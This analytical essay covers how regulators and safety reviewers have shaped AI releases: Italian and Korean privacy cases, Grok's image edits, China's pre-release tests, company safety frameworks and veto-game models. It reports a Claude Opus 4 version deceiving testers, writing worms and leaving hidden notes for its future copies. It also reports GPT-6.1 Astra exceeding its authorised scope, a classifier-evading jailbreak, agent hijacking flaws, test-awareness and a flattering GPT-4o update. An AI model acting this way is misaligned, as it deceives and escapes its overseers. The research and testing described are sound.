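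The judgment does not affect the March 2023 block, because OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the new campaign. In Europe, a national authority's threat of a block therefore remains more credible than its threat of a fine. The block took effect at once and led to changes within weeks, whereas the fine took 19 months and then failed in court. A national authority can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, even against a company with an EU establishment.

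A company that faces fines in several countries now has a reason to obtain recognition in one of them before any authority finishes its case. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that OpenAI founded its subsidiary four days after the data breach, but that the court made no finding on whether it intended to escape the Garante. OpenAI says it had been preparing the subsidiary before the breach.

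### DeepSeek in South Korea and Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, became widely known outside China in January 2025, when its chatbot app topped download charts. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions late that month. The commission also analyzed the app itself and found that it was sending user information to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek acknowledged the shortcomings. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the commission expected the fixes to take a long time and that DeepSeek agreed to its recommendation to suspend the service until they were complete.

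The suspension, which began on February 15, was narrower than Italy's block of ChatGPT. It stopped only new downloads of the app and left the web version open, according to Apostol's *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea*. DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so other companies could keep offering the model.

DeepSeek made most of its changes before the commission announced its findings on April 24, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes:

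- On March 17 it let users keep their conversations out of training.
- On March 28 it submitted a revised privacy policy. It removed a clause about recording users' typing rhythms, a practice that it said it had never begun.
- On April 10 it stopped sending users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek had defended the transfers as necessary to improve its service and security, but the commission saw no need to send entire prompts.
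- It added age checks and repaired several security weaknesses.

Stopping the transfers was probably the most useful of these changes, because it affected what happened to people's data as well as what DeepSeek told them about it. DeepSeek had defended the transfers before it stopped them, which suggests that the commission's pressure mattered.

The commission then recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already transferred, and publish its privacy policy in Korean. These recommendations were not binding, but if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, they would have the force of a correction order. DeepSeek would then have 60 days to report what it had done, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The European Commission can similarly make voluntary commitments binding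 under the AI Act.

Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. Lee (2025) reported in *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* that DeepSeek had formally accepted the recommendations. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial. DeepSeek had published a Korean policy and told users that they could refuse to have their data transferred, but a commission official said that nobody had yet verified the deletion of the old prompts. Verifying a deletion, unlike checking a published policy, requires evidence from the company that held the data.

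Lee calls the suspension "self-imposed", while the commission had recommended it. Both descriptions are accurate, and each side has a reason to prefer its own. The commission later presented its work on DeepSeek in a government competition for good administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*. No official publicly threatened an order if DeepSeek refused, so the recommendation is better described as pressure than as a threatened block.

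Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted faster against DeepSeek but achieved less. On January 28, 2025, it asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. OpenAI had responded to a similar order by offering changes, but DeepSeek disputed the Garante's authority, so the two sides had little to negotiate.

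DeepSeek was more cooperative in a separate case in Italy, where the competition authority objected that the company did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed its investigation in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings, so this case also led to a notice to users.

### Grok's image editing

Regulators mostly objected to how the companies behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek handled data, but they objected to what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or wearing less.

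Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. On January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under a law that allows it to ask a court to block a service. X had first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer let anyone edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia restored access on January 23, and Indonesia restored it conditionally at the start of February.

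Reuters published an independent retest on February 3. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues and asked Grok to sexualise them, often stating that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, after Malaysia restored access. Rival chatbots refused similar requests.

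Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such images in large numbers. The company had fixed the most visible part of the problem, but the chatbot still complied with many private requests. A reviewer who had checked only the public account would have concluded that the safeguard worked. The test was small and does not show what users in Malaysia or Indonesia could do, because the limits might have been stricter there.

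The blocks probably sped up the restrictions, but xAI was under other pressure at the time. Victims, politicians and the press were criticizing the company, and California's attorney general was investigating it. The European Commission opened its case on January 26, after the restrictions were announced, so that case can't have caused them.

### Launches withheld from the European Union

A developer can also hold a product back from a market before a regulator blocks it. In June 2023, Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU within days. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said publicly that Google had given it neither a detailed briefing nor the required assessment of the risks to people's data. Google postponed the launch by about a month, although the commission never issued an order. Google launched Bard in July after responding to the commission's objection. It gave users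 more information and more control over their data, and agreed to report back to the commission after three months.

Meta's case is less clear. In June 2024 the Irish commission asked Meta to delay training its models on the public posts of European adults. Meta agreed, then said it could not offer its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being because the product would be second-rate without local data. The regulator had not objected to the assistant itself. In March 2025 Meta launched a text-only version in Europe that it had not trained on European users' data. This suggests a limited launch had been possible earlier, although Meta said it had spent the months in between discussing the product with regulators.

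In July 2024 Meta also decided to withhold from the EU an upcoming model that could process images, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. No regulator had publicly objected to the model. Withholding it put pressure on European politicians by showing voters and businesses what they might lose under strict rules, but a company with real doubts about the law might also have withheld it. A company's decision to withhold a product is weak evidence that regulators blocked it if the company cites no specific objection from them.

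### China's review before release

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Unlike the European authorities in the earlier cases, the administration reviews what the model will and won't answer before the public can use it.

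A technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, set out what companies had to test. It covered 31 risks, from undermining state power and socialism to discrimination and violations of privacy. It affected several design choices:

| Part of the service | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Training data | Sample each source before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful |
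| Keyword filter | At least 10,000 forbidden terms |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Refuse no more than 5% |

Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, a company could pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The company runs the tests itself or hires an assessor to run them. Officials then review the results and question the model themselves.

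The Financial Times described this process in July 2024. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked other companies for advice, and passed months later after some guesswork and adjustment. As in the veto-threat model, the company learned that there was a problem but not how much it had to change. The account also suggests that officials tested for more than what was on a published checklist.

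The review clearly affects how models are designed, because Chinese chatbots decline or deflect questions about subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But these refusals don't show that the models are safer, since a model that refuses to discuss Chinese politics is no harder to misuse for a cyberattack. Some of the other requirements, such as those on privacy, may protect users, but it is difficult to tell how much because a single pass mark covers all 31 risks.

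China has since extended its rules to services that imitate a human companion. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to an AI, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user mentioned suicide. Final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents with human-like personalities. Companies can comply by removing a feature instead of making it safer, and these two could do so before officials had refused anything.

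### The European Commission's powers over models

Privacy authorities can stop a company from using personal data, but a model may be dangerous without violating anybody's privacy. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026, apply to general-purpose models themselves. The Commission can take several steps before it restricts one:

1. Independent scientists who advise the Commission can send it a formal alert about a model.
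2. The Commission can ask the developer for documents and information, and may open a structured dialogue first.
3. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
4. It can ask the developer to comply with the Act or, if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern, to reduce the risk.
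5. It can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that does not.

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the Act, so a developer can't move its case to a different authority by opening an office in another country, as happened in OpenAI's GDPR case. But models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also appears not to have restricted any model in the first months of its new powers, so developers have no past decisions to show how readily it would use them.

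### Changes to notices and changes to models

Developers were quickest to meet demands for notices, opt-out forms and declared ages. OpenAI took 17 days after receiving the Garante's list, and DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy within four days of the commission's findings. These changes cost little, leave the product almost as useful as before, and let a regulator check compliance by visiting a website. Regional limits are also quick, since a company can impose them without changing the product for anyone else, but they protect only people in that region. Proper age verification took longer, and OpenAI introduced it only in the one country that had demanded it.

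Developers found it harder to change how their models behaved. OpenAI could not reliably correct false statements about people, and Grok still made many of the images that had caused the blocks after xAI announced limits. Chinese developers did change their models' answers, though the process could take months. Their models had to pass a test of those answers before launch, whereas the Garante let ChatGPT return based on OpenAI's report.

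How quickly a company complies is a poor measure of a regulator's influence. Privacy authorities mostly asked for things a company could do quickly, and they might have waited much longer if they had made a model's return depend on the answers it gave.

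## Safety reviewers inside and outside the company

A company's own safety staff can examine a model months before any regulator sees it, and they can see discarded versions and private test results. But they work for the people whose launch they may want to stop. Outside evaluators are more independent but see less, and they usually need the company's permission to test the model.

### How a company refuses its own model

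OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) details an internal review that covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

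The review has six steps:

1. OpenAI's staff test what the model can do, using a version that rarely refuses, and report the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report on the safeguards and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.
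5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
6. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership but cannot block a deployment. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can accept a risk that the group considers too high. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The group aims to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which favours narrow fixes over long delays.

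In the veto models, a developer can ignore a strict reviewer if a more lenient minister can overrule that reviewer. Similarly, a product team only has to satisfy the chief executive, who can overrule the group. The group's influence therefore depends on the consequences the chief executive would face for doing so. OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so directors and staff can find out if the chief executive ignored an objection.

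Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more power to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who jointly with the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. The officer also approves relevant training and release decisions. This power is closer to a veto, although the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, only after deciding.

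At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before a potentially dangerous model is released. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) doesn't identify this body, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who decide are also responsible for getting the model out on time. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin.

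| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the thresholds | Leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes |
| Who tests | Staff, sometimes outsiders | Staff, sometimes outsiders | Staff, sometimes outsiders |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and other staff | Internal and external experts |
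| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and the officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who else has a say | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | Not specified |

### Clauses that weaken the threat

If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

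To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. These conditions prevent OpenAI from using the clause to lower its standard without public notice, but the standard could still fall to just above that of its least careful competitor. The advisory group also considers the risk from rivals' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, which requires no public announcement.

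Google DeepMind allows something similar but does not require an announcement. If another public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It argues that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges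 that this situation has not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Some promises to delay remain:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
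- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches their protections.

Both promises depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic may not have. They also apply only to models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a field that normally advances ninefold in a year advances 81-fold instead. The company revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, saying it had been hard to apply.

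A company that writes its own threshold can change it shortly before a release. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on employees stealing a model. That may be right, but a regulator's standard would have been harder for the company to change so late.

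According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that the February revision broke the company's commitments, and some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. In the commitment model of veto threats, a public pledge works because breaking it harms whoever made it. Anthropic suffered some of that harm through criticism but kept operating, which probably makes similar pledges less credible in future. The defence of the revision is that a promise to pause regardless of what rivals did was never very believable, so a weaker promise that the company would keep may be worth more.

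The revision did not end voluntary delays. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even where neither promise applies, and in November Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks. But outsiders could not have counted on that delay in advance, whereas under the earlier pledge they at least knew when to expect one.

State law could make companies more likely to follow their internal rules. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published safety framework. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less in that framework, or to put stricter promises in a separate document. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents.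 A company could therefore break its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It put the model in simulated situations where deception would help it reach a goal, and in most of them told it to pursue that goal at all costs. Anthropic's system card of May 2025 reports that the model deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying this version, either publicly or internally. In some runs the model tried to write self-propagating computer worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

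Anthropic did not release that version. It attributed part of the problem to the model's willingness to follow harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a developer or business customer gives a model) and reduced this willingness with further training. Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final version. Anthropic wrote that it had no comparable formal results for the released model, but that other findings made it confident the model behaved roughly like others on the market.

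Apollo's advice probably did not cause most of the repair. Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour in the same early version, and developers normally keep training a model before release. The advice did add independent confirmation, and once Anthropic published it, customers and officials could ask what had changed.

A retest by Apollo would have helped distinguish a redesign from a narrow fix. If the extra training only made the model ignore instructions to pursue a goal at all costs, the model might still deceive people for reasons of its own. Apollo could have checked for this by varying its scenarios. Anthropic's other tests may have covered this possibility, but in that case the company was evaluating its own fix.

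For a different risk, a binding internal rule affected how Anthropic released Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if it could not rule out that a model would significantly help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it launched the model with those protections even though it had not established that they were necessary. No comparable rule made the release depend on Apollo's deception tests.

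### The decisions on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical cyber level. It had concluded this the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. After more tests, it formally placed Astra at that level on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

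Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needed. The framework did not yet specify them, though OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI was therefore revising its rules for dangerous models while developing one it wanted to sell.

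OpenAI paused some training, including work on Astra and future versions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It linked the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different unreleased model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for tightening its safeguards, so it is hard to tell whether the framework would have led to a pause without the break-in.

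The changes to Astra went beyond a new filter:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions.
- It added monitoring that can stop actions that may be unauthorised. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.
- It isolated the model more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints, the saved copies that a developer makes during training, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes.
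- It limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI began a staged release on September 3, first to selected organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. Since the company accepted this drawback and the expense of monitoring, the changes were probably more than an attempt to look careful. How much they lowered the risk depends mainly on how reliably the public version refuses persistent attackers.

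Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee had the final decision. OpenAI presented the decision as the company's, so it is unclear whether the advisory group pushed for restrictions that executives resisted, or everyone agreed. OpenAI also had outside reasons to be careful, since the government had forced Fable 5 off the market in June and Anthropic was already limiting its least restricted cyber model to selected partners.

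The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a refusal. Reuters reported on September 28, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It added that such decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, under the oversight of the board's safety committee. It is unclear from that wording who first objected to the release and whether anyone had to be overruled.

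OpenAI's new process requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. The first review closes a gap in OpenAI's earlier practice, which let employees use a model before outside testers had finished. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. It traces these safeguards to the July break-in, so the GPT-6.1 decision alone cannot account for them.

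### Disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

Internal review can also fail because managers never send the reviewers the model. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review important releases before launch. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The conflict that led to his dismissal included disputes over whether he had told the truth about the safety board's approvals.

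Three episodes are in dispute or were at first:

| Episode | The critical account | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to GPT-4, winter 2022 | Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three additions. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved one | OpenAI's later leadership rejected Toner's general account of events at the company |
| Microsoft's test of Bing in India, 2022 | Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval | Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version without prior review |
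| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model needed no review. OpenAI's top lawyer told her he had not said so | OpenAI stood by an outside investigation that supported Altman's leadership |

The first and third accounts come from Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) in *The Wall Street Journal*. Murati later gave a similar account in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the Indian test public in Kevin Roose's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) in *The New York Times*. The Indian test is the best established of the three because Microsoft eventually confirmed it against its own interest.

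The law firm WilmerHale, which conducted the outside investigation, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not over concerns about product safety. Toner said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accounts are partly compatible, because a director could have thought the three additions safe and still lost trust in a chief executive who misreported their approval. The disagreement is mainly over whether Altman misled anyone and whether that justified his dismissal.

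These episodes show that whoever decides which releases need review can make a veto irrelevant, though none shows that a dangerous model reached the public. The Indian test was small, and the safety board might have approved it. OpenAI's current framework formally addresses the problem by giving the advisory group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but the leadership can still act without the group.

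A launch deadline can weaken a safety review even if no one skips the review. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date in May. Staff said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Both accounts may be true if testers completed every required test but had no time to investigate surprising results.

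In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o because automated tests looked good and users in a trial liked it, even though some of its expert testers thought it felt "slightly off". The update flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would in future treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement.

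### Fixes for testers without a veto

US and British government testers brought about changes in 2025 even though they had no power to block a model. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US testers at CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI, an attacker could, under certain conditions, take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

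The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse over several months and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing its enforcement and further training its classifiers.

The institutes' work with Anthropic led to a more far-reaching change. Testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the company's classifiers missed them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not just the one example. This was closer to a redesign than what it did for Fable 5 under a government order, which was to train a classifier against one reported technique. Testers can therefore prompt a substantive repair without the power to block a deployment.

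These accounts may make voluntary testing look better than it is, because they come from the companies, which have little reason to publicise reports they ignored. Both institutes belong to governments, so a developer might also cooperate to avoid later regulation. But in 2025 neither institute had publicly threatened to block these products, so the fixes are better evidence of what information can achieve than fixes made after June 2026 would be.

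### When information is enough

If a flaw would cost a developer more in lost customers and bad press than it would cost to repair, the developer will usually repair it as soon as it learns of it, without being forced to. In those cases, a reviewer's power to block deployment adds nothing. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent are an example, since they endangered the company's own customers and took a day to fix.

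If repairing a flaw costs the developer 3, including the delay, and leaving it would cost an expected 2, then telling the developer about the flaw is not enough to make the repair worthwhile. But if a reviewer might also block the model, which would cost the developer another 5, any chance of a block above 20% makes the repair worthwhile. The power to block therefore matters most when the repair is expensive or the harm would fall mainly on people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

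A veto also matters when the reviewer and the company disagree about the evidence. Anthropic considered the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 order minor, so another report describing it would probably not have changed the company's mind. But a reviewer with a veto can do more harm than an adviser when it overestimates a danger, because it can force an expensive repair that protects nobody.

A veto may also reduce what a reviewer gets to see. Anthropic let government testers examine early versions of its safeguards, when weaknesses were plentiful and still easy to fix. A company might show less to a reviewer who could use those weaknesses to stop the launch. One solution would be to have one team help developers find flaws early and another judge the finished model. The second team would still need the first team's findings, because otherwise the developer could leave the hardest problems out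 of the final evidence.

### Access, payment and time

The developer usually chooses its outside evaluators and decides how long they can use the model, so an evaluator who writes a harsh report risks not being invited back. Governments can also cut off access, as the Trump administration did when it barred testers outside the United States.

Payment also makes reviewers dependent on the companies they review. METR has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still cannot evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates.

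Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports address several of these problems. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can also request a review. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

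Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by then, so a critical review would come too late to inform their decision, though it could still embarrass the company or influence the next decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. A full outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the trust requests one.

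OpenAI published its own principles for outside audits in September 2026. According to the Russian-language report *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), auditors would check the company's safety claims, test important safeguards and investigate serious incidents. The company and the auditor would agree on the scope beforehand, and limits on access would protect intellectual property. The audits would not be tied to particular releases, which gives auditors more time but makes the audits less likely to finish before a launch. OpenAI says the findings could directly affect its safety case for a model, but that does not give auditors a veto.

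Outside evaluators may be unable to reach a conclusion if they have too little time. In January 2026, Apollo received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release. The model's responses mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought a meaningful assessment would require substantial further experiments, so it did not give a formal assessment. Anthropic did not need Apollo's approval, so it released the model on schedule. If the release had required a completed assessment, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give Apollo more time.

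## Contesting the decision, the reviewer and the power to block

A developer can ignore an outside evaluator that has no veto. When a reviewer can block the release, the developer has to comply or contest the decision. It can contest the decision by disputing the evidence, asking a court to overturn it, attacking the reviewer's competence or motives, or trying to change the law that gives the reviewer this power.

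Of the ways to contest a decision, only disputing the evidence directly concerns the model. When Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Claude Fable 5, anyone with access to those models could check the claim. A court mostly asks whether the reviewer had the authority to act and followed the rules. OpenAI defeated its Italian fine on those grounds, without any ruling on whether it had broken data protection law. An attack on the reviewer is relevant to how far the decision should be trusted, but a biased reviewer can still be right that a model is dangerous. Changing the law usually takes too long to help the model in dispute.

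Courts can also impose a block without a regulator's order. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to further tests of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Reviewers make mistakes, so contesting a block isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. Suppose 20% of blocks are mistaken, every wrongly blocked developer contests, and a quarter of the rightly blocked ones do too. Half of all challenges would then come from wrongly blocked developers. A developer's conduct during the dispute is better evidence of its intentions. One that shares its data and proposes a test that would settle the dispute is more believable than one that refuses a retest.

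### Refusals meant for an audience

In the earlier veto models, refusals happen mostly because the proposer misjudges the receiver. Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty proposed a different reason in 2000. In their "blame game" model, which Cameron and McCarty summarise, Congress knows what the president would sign but voters do not. Voters think less of a president the further his views seem to be from theirs, so the president wants to seem moderate and a hostile Congress wants him to seem extreme. Congress may therefore send an extreme president a bill it knows he will veto, so that voters learn how extreme he is.

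An example on the same scale of releases, from 0 (no release) to 1 (light safeguards), can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose the public thinks there is a 20% chance that the reviewer is strict, with an ideal release of 0.1, and an 80% chance that it is moderate, with an ideal of 0.4. The public's ideal is looser than either. The developer knows which type of reviewer it faces. It gives 40% of its weight to the release and 60% to making the reviewer look strict, while the reviewer gives 80% to the release and 20% to looking moderate.

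Both kinds of reviewer would accept a release at 0.26, so the public would learn nothing from that offer. The developer would gain 0.4 × 0.26, or 0.104, compared with no release. If the developer instead submits a version at 0.875, a strict reviewer blocks it. The public's estimate of the reviewer's ideal then falls from 0.34 to 0.1, which is worth 0.6 × 0.24, or 0.144, to the developer. The developer therefore prefers a refusal when the reviewer is strict, even though the two could have agreed on a release.

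Without an audience, a moderate reviewer would refuse anything above 0.8, but it would now accept the version at 0.875 because a block would make the reviewer look strict. The fear of blame therefore leads to a looser release when the reviewer is moderate and prevents an agreement when the reviewer is strict.

McCarty later worked out when such refusals can happen. Let d and r be the weights that the developer and the reviewer give to the release, π the public's estimate of the chance that the reviewer is strict, m and e the moderate and strict ideals, and q the reversion point. The developer prefers a refusal to an agreement with a strict reviewer if

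(1/d − 1/r)(1 − π)(m − e) > 2(e − q).

In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.2. The condition can hold only if the reviewer gives more weight to the release than the developer does. It also fails if the public already considers the reviewer strict (here, if π exceeds 47%), since people would then learn little from a refusal. A second condition, π(1/d − 1/r) < 2, limits how little the developer can care about the release. If the developer cares less than that, the public can no longer learn anything reliable from its offers.

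Groseclose and McCarty found that presidents' job approval ratings fell after vetoes, as the model predicts. This supports the model but doesn't confirm it, since voters might also dislike a veto because they wanted the bill or because they dislike open conflict. Gilmour's 2001 study tested the assumption about information more directly. Vetoes that came from misjudgement should surprise people, but newspapers had predicted most of them. Another study found signs of the blame game in veto threats under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush.

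Blame games probably explain only a minority of failed veto threats, since Cameron and colleagues suspected them in only five of the 33 failures they studied. In the model, voters learn about the president from a veto but never about Congress, which is a limitation when applying it to products.

### When a public refusal would help a developer or a regulator

A public refusal of an AI model would affect how people see the developer as well as the reviewer. Customers may conclude that the model is dangerous or the company careless. A developer with a costly flagship model also cares a lot about releasing it, which makes the condition for a blame game hard to meet. Anthropic, with its share sale approaching, had little to gain from a second blocked model.

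The tactic makes more sense when the developer cares little about the product and a lot about the rules. Meta's 2024 decision to withhold an image-processing model from the European Union fits this description better than the Fable 5 case does. But no regulator had refused the model, so Meta was at most assigning blame for a refusal it expected.

A regulator that is seen as too lenient can gain from publicly blocking a model. After a widely reported attack, a block may improve the regulator's standing even if the model was not responsible. A regulator that wants more money or wider powers has a similar reason to prefer a public order to having the developer fix the model privately. So a regulator's choice to act publicly is weak evidence of how dangerous it thought the model was.

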